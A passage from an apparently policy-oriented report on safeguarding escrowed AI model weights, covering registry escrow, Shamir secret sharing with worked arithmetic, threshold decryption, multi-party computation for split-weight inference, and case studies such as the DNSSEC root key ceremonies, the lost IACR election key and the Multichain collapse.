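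Escrowed data is of little use if nobody is ready to run the service, so ICANN has five-year contracts with emergency operators. ICANN's *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)* lists CIRA in Canada, CNNIC in China and Nominet in Britain. The escrow agents are also in several countries, and ICANN's *Registry Data Escrow* lists contacts in China, Germany, the Netherlands and Russia, among others. But each registry uses only one agent at a time, so having many approved agents makes it easier to replace one but doesn't make any particular deposit harder to seize.

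In 2016 and 2017, ICANN rehearsed the whole process by staging takeovers of three domain endings that were about to close and had no outside customers. *EBERO Exercises* (Arias, 2017) reports that the escrow deposit reached ICANN between about 31 and 68 hours after the simulated failure. These times are counted from the failure, not from ICANN's request to the agent, so they don't necessarily mean that an agent was late. The public directory of names was working again after two days in the fastest exercise and five and a half in the slowest. The teams found 44 problems in the first exercise, 37 in the second and 20 in the third. A different emergency operator ran each exercise, so the decline may not be due to learning alone. Still, finding 44 problems with a nearly empty database suggests that a written procedure can leave out a lot. Emergency operators must now test their readiness at least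 once a year, according to ICANN's *SSR2 Implementation Documentation 24.1*.

The first real takeover involved the domain ending .wed, which belonged to Atgron, a small American company that charged couples about $50 a year for a wedding address and $30,000 to renew it after two years. .wed had about 40 names left when Atgron's contract with the firm that ran its technical systems expired in late 2017. ICANN can bring in an emergency operator when a registry's public directory is down for more than 24 hours in a week. Murphy (2017), in *As .wed goes EBERO, did the first new gTLD just fail?*, cites several unnamed sources who said somebody had switched the directory off deliberately to meet this condition, because losing the directory would harm customers less than losing anything else. ICANN confirmed that it had known the failure was coming and had worked to limit the damage. Nominet took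 over in December. Murphy doesn't say whether Nominet rebuilt the database from the escrow deposit or received the data directly from the outgoing firm.

Atgron then contested the termination of its contract through mediation and arbitration and lost in 2020, according to Domain Incite's *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures*. Nominet continued to look after the existing addresses throughout. In the hospital's escrow, a dispute like this could have blocked the release of the deposit for the same three years.

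The network engineer Bill Woodcock criticized the takeover in *DESI to Be Placed in the Emergency Back-end Registry Operator Program* (2023). He complained that the .wed registry was fully functional and that the emergency operator had ignored offers of an orderly handover. Later takeovers seem to have gone better. Nominet's *Emergency Rescue* describes the 2024 transfer of .nowruz as the first to keep the domain ending's security signatures intact throughout.

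Nominet looks after seven domain endings and attributes all the takeovers to business failure. It adds that several technical operators broke the downtime limits in the early years, but ICANN chose to fix the faults in place because a takeover was so complicated. Custodians of a model reserve might hesitate in the same way, with much more at stake. The .wed case also shows that someone can easily trigger a precisely measured release condition on purpose. This was apparently done for the customers' benefit, but anyone who wanted a model's weights could try the same thing.

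### Offers to escrow AI models

Some escrow companies now offer to hold AI models. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* advertises a service covering weights, training data, the instructions that customers write for a model, deployment settings and access credentials. The page is marketing, so it is not evidence of how well the service works. It names no developer that has deposited a model and describes no case in which a model was released.

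The contract has the usual three parties and allows time for disputes before release. Codekeeper suggests extra release conditions for AI, such as a large price rise, a sustained decline in the model's performance or the withdrawal of a particular version. Its cheapest verification is an automated scan, while in the most expensive, engineers try to rebuild and run the system in an isolated environment. The company rightly warns that an AI deposit can pass a file check and still fail to run.

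A business that builds a service on a closed model usually can't deposit the model's weights, because it has never had them. It can deposit its own instructions and settings, but these are of little use if the model disappears. This is the same problem as with the spell-checker, but here the missing component provides most of the service's function. Codekeeper acknowledges that the provider typically keeps ownership of the underlying model.

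The big developers would have to agree, and they have little commercial reason to. Pinsent Masons observes that Microsoft wouldn't put its mass-market source code into escrow for millions of users, and that suppliers are more willing when they have written software for one customer or expect substantial fees from it. The same is probably true of AI developers. A company that retires models after little more than a year would find it particularly hard to accept that withdrawing a model triggers the release of its weights, because it would have to keep giving customers weights it still regards as trade secrets. A large government buyer, or a regulator with leverage like ICANN's, would have a better chance of persuading developers.

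### If the developer is captured

Commercial escrow is designed for cases where a supplier can't or won't do its job. A captured developer might still be solvent, answer every support request and launch new models on time, and then none of the standard release conditions would apply.

Some negotiated release conditions come closer to covering improper control of the developer. SCL lists a change of control, the loss of key managers or engineers, and an event of force majeure (an outside event that prevents a party from performing) that lasts longer than a set period. It also suggests that customers can ask for release when such an event is reasonably likely, before it happens. A change of control would include a hostile purchase, but not a case where a government leaves the shareholders and directors in place and privately tells them what to do. A condition such as "the developer has come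 under improper control" would cover both, but somebody would have to decide whether it was true, probably under pressure and with incomplete evidence.

The right to object makes this worse. It seldom causes trouble in ordinary escrow because the supplier is often defunct. A captured developer would have the money, lawyers and motive to object, and under the common procedure one objection stops the release until a court or arbitrator rules. If the government that captured the developer also controls the courts, a ruling may never come. Immediate release is risky too, because if the weights leak, a judge can't undo that by ordering the customer to return the disk. It would be less risky to let the agent run the model on its own machines and use it to answer the beneficiary's questions during the dispute, without giving anyone the file.

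The developer might not need to object, because ordinary escrow agreements are easy to end. The agent normally returns the deposit if the agreement ends without a release. The Computer & Internet Lawyer reports that suppliers want escrow to stop when their duty to maintain the software stops, which for a retired model would be roughly the day of the deposit. The article also advises that supplier and customer should be able to dismiss the agent at any time. A depositor that pays the fees can also stop paying them. An agreement for a reserve would have to run for a fixed term of decades, with the fees paid in advance, and the developer should not be able to withdraw the deposit or replace the agent on its own. Daily automatic updates, which Codekeeper offers, would also be dangerous if a new deposit could overwrite an old one. The .web rules require the agent to keep each deposit for only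 a year, and tampering might take longer to discover.

Even with better terms, an escrow agent is one company, with staff and premises that some government can reach. Under the .web agreement, an agent that receives a court order for the deposits must notify ICANN and the registry, unless the law forbids it, and give them time to challenge the order. The agent can state its own position, but the other two are responsible for the challenge. In a similar agreement for model weights, one of those two would be the developer, and a captured developer could decline to challenge the order. The beneficiary would then have to challenge it alone, assuming the agent was allowed to tell it about the order.

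An escrow agent can surrender a usable copy only if it can read the deposit. ICANN's agents can, since they have to decrypt each file to check it. The Computer & Internet Lawyer generally advises against encrypted deposits because a customer might discover after the release that the password doesn't work. That is good advice for a hospital worried about a failing supplier, but an unencrypted deposit of a valuable model gives the escrow company's employees, and anyone who can coerce them, a complete working copy.

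The same article describes an alternative for suppliers that insist on encryption. The agent holds the encrypted files and the customer holds the key. The agent tests a copy of the key once to check that it opens the deposit, then destroys the copy. For a model, an independent inspector could do the test on an isolated machine and leave the agent with only the encrypted file. Seizing the deposit would then achieve little, but the beneficiary would hold the only key and could lose it or be forced to give it up.

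## Splitting a key so that several holders must agree

If leaving the only key with one person is too risky, the depositor can use secret sharing to split it into pieces, called shares, and give them to several people. A chosen number of holders can rebuild the key together, and any smaller group learns nothing about it. The best-known method comes from Adi Shamir's paper *How to Share a Secret* (1979).

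Shamir's "How to Share a Secret" starts with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method enforces the same rule with arithmetic, and each scientist holds only one number.

### Three points on a curve

Three points determine a parabola, but infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points. The depositor can choose a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the secret, and give each of five holders one point on it. Any three holders can then work out the curve and read off the secret, which makes this a 3-of-5 scheme. A scheme is called t-of-n if any t of the n holders are enough.

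On ordinary graph paper two points might still give something away, for example if the holders knew that all the numbers were small. Shamir avoids this by calculating modulo a prime number, which means dividing every result by the prime and keeping only the remainder. A real 256-bit data key needs a prime larger than the key, but 17 is enough for an example. Suppose the secret is 11 and the depositor picks 3 and 5 at random for the other two coefficients:

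q(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x² (mod 17)

| Holder (x) | 11 + 3x + 5x² | Share (remainder after dividing by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 | 37 | 3 |
| 3 | 65 | 14 |
| 4 | 103 | 1 |
| 5 | 151 | 15 |

The depositor hands out the shares and erases the polynomial. Years later holders 1, 3 and 5 meet. A standard formula, Lagrange interpolation, gives each of them a weight that depends only on which holders are present. For holder 1 it is

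(3 × 5) / ((3 − 1) × (5 − 1)) = 15/8.

Modulo 17, dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 15, because 8 × 15 = 120 leaves a remainder of 1. The weight is therefore 15 × 15 = 225, which leaves 4. The same calculation gives 3 for holder 3 and 11 for holder 5. The holders multiply their shares by these weights and add up the results:

4 × 2 + 3 × 14 + 11 × 15 = 215 = 12 × 17 + 11.

The remainder is 11, the secret.

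If only holders 1 and 3 turn up, they lack holder 5's share, *y*, and know only that the secret is 4 × 2 + 3 × 14 + 11*y*, or 16 + 11*y* modulo 17. If *y* is 0 the secret is 16, if *y* is 1 it is 10, and if *y* is 2 it is 4. Because 17 is prime, each of the 17 possible values of *y* gives a different secret. The depositor chose the coefficients at random, so all 17 are equally likely. A faster computer wouldn't help the two holders narrow them down.

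A share is about as long as the secret, so for a real data key each holder needs to keep only about 33 bytes and a holder number. Some holders can have more shares than others. In Shamir's example, a company president has three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one, and signing a cheque requires three. A model reserve could likewise give a constitutional court two shares.

### Choosing the threshold

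In a t-of-n scheme, t dishonest holders can together leak the key, and the key is lost if n − t + 1 holders go missing. In a 3-of-5 scheme, both numbers are three. Three holders can also block a release indefinitely by refusing to cooperate. Shamir recommends setting n to 2t − 1, as in the 3-of-5 scheme. If a fire destroys two of the five shares and a thief copies two of the remaining three, the owners can still recover the key, but the thief can't.

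Suppose that over the life of the deposit each holder has a 5% chance of giving the share to the wrong people and a 10% chance of losing it, independently of the others. There are ten ways to pick three holders out of five, so the chance that exactly three give their shares to the wrong people is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.11%. Adding the chances of four or five brings the total to 0.12%. The other figures are calculated the same way.

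| Arrangement | Chance of a leak | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 5% | 10% |
| Five holders with complete copies | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 41% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 0.09% |

Requiring all five holders to agree almost rules out a leak, but it raises the chance of losing the key to nearly 50%. The 5-of-9 scheme has a lower risk of both leak and loss than 3-of-5, provided the depositor can find four more holders who are just as reliable.

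The 0.12% risk of a leak under 3-of-5 assumes that each share is exposed independently of the others. A 1% chance of a single event that exposes every share, such as a flaw in software that all the holders use, would raise that risk to about 1.1%. Adding more holders who use the same software would not reduce the risk from such a flaw.

### Checking shares and renewing them

In the basic scheme, a holder who is given a wrong number, by accident or on purpose, won't find out until somebody tries to recover the key. Verifiable secret sharing lets holders check their numbers before then. In a version that the cryptographer Paul Feldman published in 1987, the depositor raises a fixed number to the power of the secret and of each other coefficient, modulo a larger prime, and publishes the results. With large numbers, this is easy to calculate but practically impossible for an ordinary computer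 to reverse.

In the example, the fixed number can be 8 and the larger prime 103 (this pair works because the powers of 8 repeat every 17 steps). The depositor publishes 8¹¹ = 23, 8³ = 100 and 8⁵ = 14, all modulo 103. Holder 2, whose share is 3, calculates 8³ = 100. The published numbers should give the same result:

23 × 100² × 14⁴ = 100 (mod 103).

The exponents 2 and 4 are *x* and *x*² for holder 2. If the depositor had sent a share of 4 instead, the holder would have got 8⁴ = 79 and could have complained at once. The check confirms that the share lies on the published curve, but not that the secret on that curve opens the model, so the custodians still need a test restore.

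If a deposit lasts decades, a thief could collect enough shares by stealing one every ten years. Shamir's remedy is to give every holder a new share from a different polynomial with the same secret. For example, the holders could add 4x + 2x², which is zero at x = 0, to the old polynomial. The five shares would become 8, 2, 10, 15 and 0. Any three of them still give 11, but a thief who combines the old shares of holders 1 and 3 with the new share of holder 5 gets 16. In later versions, known as proactive secret sharing, each holder contributes a random polynomial of this kind, so nobody has to know the secret to renew the shares.

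At the invented theft rate of 1% per year used earlier for copies of the weights, a thief would have an 11% chance of collecting three of five shares within 30 years. If the holders renewed their shares every year, the chance would fall to about 0.03%. But renewal works only if the holders erase their old shares. Three former holders who each kept a share from the same year could still rebuild the key, because renewal changes the shares but not the key.

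### Using a key that nobody has seen

In the basic scheme, someone has to create the key and a machine has to reassemble it. Shamir's cheque-signing device reassembles the key each time it signs, then destroys its temporary copy. Newer methods avoid both steps. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes distributed key generation, in which the holders create a key together without ever assembling it. In a typical version, each holder generates a random polynomial and sends every other holder one point on it. Each holder then adds up the points it received, and the total is its share of a key that nobody chose or knows.

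The holders can also calculate a matching public key, which anyone can use to encrypt something for the group. Threshold decryption lets them open it without combining their shares. If the five shares in the example had come from such a process, the private key would be 11 and the public key 8¹¹ = 23 modulo 103. One common type of encryption would then work like this:

1. The depositor wants to protect the number 5, which stands for the data key of a model. It picks a random number, say 2, and stores 8² = 64 and 5 × 23² = 70 in the envelope.
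2. When the release condition is met, holders 1, 3 and 5 each raise 64 to the power of their own share. They send the results, 79, 23 and 30, to the recipient.
3. The recipient combines them using the Lagrange weights from before as powers: 79⁴ × 23³ × 30¹¹ = 14.
4. Dividing 70 by 14 gives 5, the data key.

Nobody has seen the 11, so the holders can keep using their shares for other deposits. This would suit a developer that retires several models a year, since the same group could guard all of them and open one without exposing the rest. But the data key for the opened model is now on the recipient's machine, and the readable weights soon will be too, so the holders have no further control over that model.

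These methods are old, but people choosing a system today have little official guidance. NIST published its first report on threshold schemes in March 2019 and the final version of its call for submissions on 20 January 2026. The call asks for detailed designs with open-source code, performance measurements and a list of relevant patents. Designers have to prove that their scheme stays secure when some holders actively cheat. They also have to discuss a way to recover after shares leak, but they don't have to build it.

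According to NIST, teams had presented 60 preview write-ups by 13 October 2026, in three rounds of 26, 10 and 24. About 40 cover digital signatures and only seven cover public-key encryption, the part a model reserve would use. NIST originally asked for complete submissions by 19 October but later said it would confirm the deadlines only after the third round. It plans an initial report for around 2027. That report will assess the submissions to inform later recommendations, so a finished standard for threshold decryption is probably years away.

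### What a quantum computer would threaten

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break most of today's public-key encryption by solving mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't feasibly solve. Nobody is known to have built one, but a deposit made in 2026 might have to stay secret until 2056, and a thief can copy encrypted material now and keep it until such a computer exists.

Shamir's shares are safe from quantum attack because fewer than t of them contain no information about the key. The encrypted weights are probably safe too. Brandão and Peralta list five levels of resistance to quantum attack, and the highest is defined by the difficulty of breaking AES-256, a widely used cipher with a 256-bit key. The best known general quantum method would need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find such a key.

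A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break an envelope that relies on RSA or elliptic curves, the two older families of public-key encryption. Once such a machine existed, a thief who had copied the envelope and the encrypted weights could open both without any holder's help. NIST plans to disallow these methods by 2035. The threshold decryption in the example has the same weakness, since it depends on the difficulty of finding the exponent from a number and its power.

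Feldman's check has a worse version of this problem, because a quantum computer could eventually calculate the key directly from the numbers published to keep the depositor honest. A variant by the cryptographer Torben Pedersen masks those numbers so that they don't reveal the key, even to a quantum computer. Shares sent over the internet are also exposed if the connection used the older encryption and somebody recorded the traffic.

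Newer public-key methods are designed to resist quantum attack, and the NIST previews include a few threshold versions of them. Brandão and Peralta also mention hybrid schemes, which combine an old method with a new one and stay secure as long as either method remains secure. The plain 1979 scheme suits a single deposit well. The depositor can encrypt the weights with a 256-bit key, split that key directly and deliver the shares by hand. This is less convenient for the holders because they have no reusable group key, but it leaves no public-key encryption to break.

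### Splitting the model instead of the key

Sharing the key controls who can open the deposit, but not what they do with the model afterwards. If custodians want a say in each use, they have to divide the model itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) discusses two main ways of doing this. Each party can hold some of the parameters, or the parties can split every parameter into secret shares and compute with the shares. The paper says that both methods still need practical demonstrations as ways to govern a model jointly.

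Dividing the parameters is the simpler option. A language model processes text through a series of layers, so different machines can hold different layers and pass the intermediate results along. Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024) tested this in *Secure Multiparty Generative AI* with Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The owner's machine kept the first and last layers and sent the rest to outside servers over the internet. On one machine, the model produced about 40 tokens per second. With the middle layers divided between two groups of servers, it produced 1.15 tokens per second for short outputs and 0.7 for longer ones, which is 33 to 56 times slower.

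Shrestha and colleagues call this secure multi-party computation, but it offers much weaker protection than secret sharing. Each outside server can read its own layers, about 41% of the parameters in this test. A thief with one part has a head start on reconstructing the model, though it is an open question how much retraining would be needed to replace the rest. The scheme also has no useful threshold, because the model can't run if any part is missing. The experiment used three servers for each part to check that they agreed, which adds more copies that can leak.

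Custodians could also apply Shamir's method to the whole weight file. Each share would then be about as large as the file, or 2.1 TB for the model priced earlier, and storing five would cost about $2,900 a year. No one could learn anything about the weights from a single share, and there would be no cipher to break. But three holders who combined their shares would still end up with an ordinary readable copy.

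### Running a model without assembling its weights

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate with numbers that none of them can see. Suppose one weight in a model is 7, and two custodians hold it as shares of 15 and 9, which add up to 7 modulo 17. To multiply the weight by a known input of 5, each custodian multiplies its own share by 5. They get 7 and 11 modulo 17, without either of them seeing the weight. These results add up to 1 modulo 17, which is correct because 7 × 5 = 35, and 35 divided by 17 leaves a remainder of 1.

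The custodians also have to hide the intermediate results, because somebody who knew the inputs and outputs of enough multiplications could solve for the weights. From then on they are multiplying two hidden numbers, which takes some preparation:

1. A separate process gives the custodians shares of two random numbers, *a* = 10 and *b* = 3, and of their product, which is 13 modulo 17.
2. To multiply a hidden weight *w* = 7 by a hidden value *x* = 5, they reveal only *w* − *a* = 14 and *x* − *b* = 2. These reveal nothing about *w* and *x*, because *a* and *b* are random.
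3. They use their shares to calculate *ab* + 14*b* + 2*a* + 14 × 2, which equals *wx*. In numbers this is 13 + 42 + 20 + 28 = 103, or 1 modulo 17.
4. They discard *a* and *b*. Using them again could reveal how two hidden numbers are related.

Running a model takes billions of these multiplications for each token, though computers can do many at once. The steps between them, such as comparing numbers or calculating exponentials, are harder to split into shares. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports that these steps, along with rounding, account for most of the remaining overhead on graphics processors. Its method ran 1.24 to 1.5 times faster than Sigma, the leading system of this type. But by default it hides only the user's text and treats the weights as public, so these speeds are not measurements of a model with split weights.

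*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted AI models, cites a system called PUMA that took about five minutes per token to run a 7-billion-parameter model between three parties. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take almost 17 hours. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 1.05 trillion would need about 12 hours per token. According to the survey, most tests stop at models the size of BERT, a 2018 language model with a few hundred million parameters at most. PUMA's figure is several years old and newer systems may be faster, but the survey still puts the delay at orders of magnitude above normal use.

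Other estimates of the slowdown are lower. Reuel and colleagues give a factor of about 100 for encrypted deep learning. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that calculations ran 50 to 200 times slower on a laptop even without communication between parties, but it tested small networks, not language models. PUMA was about 12,000 times slower than the slightly larger, ordinary Llama model in the layer-splitting test. The hardware was different, so the comparison is rough, but a factor of 100 is probably too low for this kind of custody.

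PUMA's figure also applies only if all three parties follow the protocol, though they may try to learn something from the data they see. A custodian under orders from a hostile government might instead send false values. Researchers are working on systems that withstand this, but the protection usually makes the computation slower.

Faster methods for private AI often leave the complete weights on one server. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) uses encryption that lets a server process a user's question without reading it, but the server has all the weights in readable form. *ROSETTA* (2026) hides the weights from the user, but one server still holds all of them. Neither would protect a reserve from the company that runs the server or from a government that can seize it.

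Running a large model on split weights is still too slow for a parliament that needs a working assistant. The method might be useful for a narrow investigation with a small model, where a court could wait five minutes for a yes-or-no answer.

### The depositor's own copy

All these methods restrict the custodians, but the depositor had the readable weights first and may have kept a copy, or forgotten one on an old server. Letting the holders generate the key doesn't change this, because the depositor doesn't need a key to read its own unencrypted copy.

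Custodians could ask to watch the developer's staff wipe the disks, but they can't know about disks nobody showed them. Although a developer can prove that it still has a file by answering random challenges about its contents, it has no comparable way to prove that it has deleted every copy. The only way to avoid this problem entirely would be to keep the weights split from the start of training, which nobody could do for a large model at the speeds above.

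## How split and escrowed keys have fared in practice

Engineers and governments have been splitting keys between several holders since at least the early 1990s. In the five cases below, nearly all the trouble came from the people, buildings and software involved, and the arithmetic of key splitting doesn't seem to have failed.

### The key at the root of internet names

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.org into network addresses. Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures so that a computer can tell a genuine answer from a forged one. The .org zone holds a signed record of example.org's keys, the root zone (the master list of domain endings) holds one of .org's keys, and a single root key signs the keys that sign the root zone. Anyone with a copy of the root key could forge the signatures at the top of this chain. IANA, the arm of ICANN that manages the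 root zone, generated the first root key in June 2010, according to its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

IANA invited outside volunteers to take part in using the key, hoping this would make people more willing to trust it. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 of them, from 17 countries, with 12 more as backups. Nobody directly affiliated with ICANN or VeriSign, which signs the root zone's contents, can serve. Fourteen of the volunteers are Crypto Officers, who help operate the key. Seven belong to a site in El Segundo, California, and seven to a replica in Culpeper, Virginia. No two officers at the same site come from the same country. The other seven volunteers hold recovery shares, which can help restore the key after a disaster.

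The root key stays inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes that sign data without releasing the key. The modules never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering, according to a volunteer's account published by APNIC, *Signing the root in public* (2025). Using a module takes at least seven people, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020).

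| To get past | The following people must cooperate |
|---|---|
| The door of the safe room | One ceremony administrator and one internal witness |
| The safes with the modules and activation cards | Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs |
| The lock on the module itself | Three of the site's seven Crypto Officers |

Recovering the root key takes five of the seven shares, which rebuild a storage key that protects the root key's backups. ICANN's staff must also fetch those backups from the safe.

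### A signing ceremony

IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* explains that IANA usually holds a ceremony four times a year. Each one authorises the keys that VeriSign will use to sign the root zone for three months, so the root key has to work for only a few hours a year. A normal ceremony goes roughly like this:

1. A month or two beforehand, VeriSign prepares a file containing the public keys for the next quarter and sends it to IANA, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).
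2. On the day, the administrator and the witness open the safe room together, and the two controllers open the safes.
3. At least three Crypto Officers unlock their own deposit boxes and take out their activation cards.
4. The officers insert the cards into the module one at a time. It will sign only after the third.
5. Staff check that the file really came from VeriSign, and the module signs the keys in it. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, so a quarter takes a whole series of them.
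6. Staff shut the module down, seal it in a numbered tamper-evident bag and return it to the safe. VeriSign receives the signatures.

External auditors attend the ceremonies, and the public can watch online. Small departures from the script are common. A Crypto Officer writing for LACNIC, which allocates internet addresses in Latin America, reported that the 57th ceremony, in April 2025, was the first without any in his two years in the role. Even so, according to IANA (2026), the audit for the period to November 2025 was the sixteenth in a row to find no exceptions in the handling of the root key.

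### How independent the seven people are

IANA calculates that if 5% of the people in trusted roles are dishonest, the chance of finding enough of them to get through these barriers is less than one in a million. The Crypto Officers provide only part of that protection, since at the same rate the chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is about 0.38%, or 1 in 270. The rest comes from the administrator, the witness and the two controllers, who are normally staff of ICANN or its affiliate. Multiplying their chances of dishonesty assumes that each of the four acts independently. If their employer told them all to cooperate, by choice or under a court order, the calculation should count them as one person.

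The officers also have less control than a 3-of-7 rule suggests. They take home the keys to their deposit boxes, but the boxes and the cards inside them stay in ICANN's building. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), a public document, sets the PIN for every card to 11223344. Anyone who controlled the building and had enough time could drill the boxes open and use the cards without any of the officers.

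This choice is defensible for ICANN, because the volunteers' main job is to make it hard to use the key secretly, and a drilled box is hard to hide. Custodians of a model reserve have more to fear from a government that acts openly. Both of ICANN's sites are in the United States, so one government could seize every module and card, whatever the officers' nationalities. The recovery shares are a better example for a model reserve, since their holders keep them outside ICANN's control.

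IANA requires the holders of those shares to prove every year that they still have them, and its policy calls for a written recovery procedure that covers even the permanent loss of more than four of the seven. Only four of the 21 volunteers who started in 2010 are still in their posts. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who held a recovery share, died in 2021, and his successor began in 2022. Nearly all the holders for a reserve meant to last thirty years will probably need to be replaced at least once.

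### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th root key signing ceremony, staff at El Segundo found that they could not open one of the safes. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said that DNSSEC would keep working and that the ceremony could move to Culpeper if necessary. A locksmith spent 20 hours drilling out the lock while staff took turns guarding the room, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020). Kim Davies, who runs IANA's services, announced a new start time just over three days after the original one in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020). This was the first delay in the ceremony's ten-year history.

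A broken safe lock did no harm at IANA because it signs keys well in advance and has a second site. Without regular key ceremonies, the fault might have gone unnoticed for years. Custodians who open a safe only in an emergency would not discover a broken lock until they needed the contents.

The pandemic was harder to deal with. ICANN had spread the volunteers around the world to reduce risk, but according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, that distance made a normal ceremony very difficult. Without new signatures, DNSSEC checks would have started to fail in July 2020, according to Domain Incite. ICANN's last resort was to ask network operators everywhere to switch the checks off, which risked widespread outages.

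Another option was for staff to use the cards of three absent volunteer officers, either by having the officers courier their box keys or by drilling the boxes open. Myasoedov (2020), replying on a mailing list, warned that using the cards without the officers present would destroy confidence in their role. ICANN chose the couriers. The officers wrapped their keys in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and sent them to California. They were to watch the ceremony on 23 April over YouTube, from countries including Mauritius, Russia and Tanzania, and take part by chat while ICANN staff stood in for them. ICANN also moved the ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo, near its own staff, and had the module produce signatures to cover nine months instead of three.

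Signing that far ahead conflicted with IANA's rule that no signature could expire more than 180 days in the future. A revision of the key management policy dated 7 April 2020, sixteen days before the ceremony, let IANA make extra signatures early and hold them back until they came within the limit. According to its *Contingency Plans for 2021 Key Signing Key Ceremonies*, ICANN again planned nine months of signatures for early 2021.

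During the 2020 ceremony, one organisation's employees held everything needed to use the root key. The volunteers had agreed to this in advance and could raise the alarm if something looked wrong, which was probably enough for a signing that anyone could inspect afterwards. It would be a bad precedent for a reserve of model weights, because if three holders of a 3-of-5 key post their shares to the same office, that office can decrypt the model by itself. Threshold decryption over the internet would let holders cooperate from home, though each would need working equipment and a secure way to use it.

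### Replacing the root key

IANA changed the root key on 11 October 2026, for only the second time. Computers that check signatures need the new public key beforehand, so IANA had published it 21 months earlier. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the registry for Japan's domain names, reports that ICANN declared the change complete on 15 October. ICANN was still assessing reports that the change had affected some systems. IANA plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it on 22 March.

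IANA generated the new key in April 2024. It had generated another in April 2023 but abandoned it because that key would have outlived support for the modules that held it, as CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* explains. IANA switched to modules from a different manufacturer and generated a fresh key there, so nobody had to move a live key from one manufacturer's equipment to the other's. Since 2024 its policy has covered both kinds of module, which presumably let the old key stay in the old hardware until its replacement took over.

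IANA can abandon a signing key and ask the world to trust a new one, but a model reserve needs the original data key to decrypt the weights it has stored. If custodians can't get that key out of an obsolete module, they lose the model. To avoid this, they would have to re-encrypt the weights under a new key before the old hardware fails, or keep shares of the key in a form that doesn't depend on any manufacturer, such as paper.

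### The election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main academic society for cryptographers, held its 2025 election with an online voting system called Helios. Voters' computers encrypted the ballots, and the three members of the election committee each held part of the key material for decrypting the result. All three had to take part so that no two of them could collude to read individual votes or fix the outcome, according to the association's statement, quoted in Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*.

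Moti Yung, a cryptographer and one of three trustees for an election at the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), permanently lost his private key. The other two trustees still had theirs, but the result could not be decrypted without all three keys, and the IACR had to hold the election again. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that Yung resigned as a trustee and that the IACR decided to require only two of the three keys in future.

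This was purely a case of loss, in a group that knows as much about key splitting as anyone. Heise's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers evidently considered collusion a much greater danger than locking themselves out. If each holder has a 10% chance of losing a share, the invented rate used earlier, needing all three shares gives a 27% chance of losing the key. Needing any two reduces that to 2.8%. Two dishonest trustees can now decrypt votes, but for a society of researchers who know one another, that risk seems well worth taking.

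The association called the loss an honest mistake. But when every key is required, any holder who dislikes a result can block it by claiming to have lost their key, and the others can't easily prove otherwise. In a reserve, a single holder under pressure from a captured government could block a release this way. A spare share helps both when a holder loses a key through carelessness and when one withholds it out of fear.

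A trial decryption before voting opened would have revealed a key that was already missing, but it couldn't have prevented a loss during the election. The members could vote again, but a model's weights could be recovered only if the developer still had the original and was willing to deposit it again.

### Multichain and the owner of the servers

Multichain was a cryptocurrency service that moved assets between blockchains. It locked a user's coins on one blockchain and issued matching tokens on another, so whoever controlled the key to the locked coins could take them. The company advertised that it protected the key with secure multi-party computation. A group of servers, or nodes, held shares of the key and produced signatures together, and supposedly no single party ever had the whole key.

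In early July 2023, somebody moved coins worth roughly $125 million out of Multichain's accounts without authorisation. The team gave its explanation in a statement on Twitter on 14 July. According to that statement:

- Chinese police had taken the chief executive, known as Zhaojun, from his home on 21 May, along with his computers, phones and hardware wallets.
- The rest of the team then found that it couldn't get into the node servers, and learned that they all ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account.
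- After the July withdrawals, his sister moved some of the remaining coins to addresses she controlled, to preserve them. Police later detained her too.
- With no access to the servers and no money, the company was closing down.

Most of this comes from the company's own statements, and the public still doesn't know for certain who moved the coins in July. If the description of the servers is right, though, splitting the key did little to protect it from anyone who controlled the cloud account where the shares were kept. Someone with that control can usually copy the account's disks, replace its software or start its machines with new credentials. Using twenty shares instead of three would not have made the key safer if they were all on servers in that account.

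All three custody failures seem to have happened within a few weeks. The team could no longer use the key after its chief executive disappeared. The police got his equipment, which counts as a surrender if the company's users had never agreed to it. Then somebody used the key to take the coins, which was as bad as a leak for the users.

Users had no easy way of seeing this beforehand. A signature that several nodes produce together looks the same on a blockchain as one from a single key, so the public record would have been the same if twenty independent companies had owned the nodes. A software audit might also have missed the problem, since the software may have worked as designed. An auditor would have had to ask who paid for each server, who could reset its password, and whether the service could run for a month without Zhaojun.

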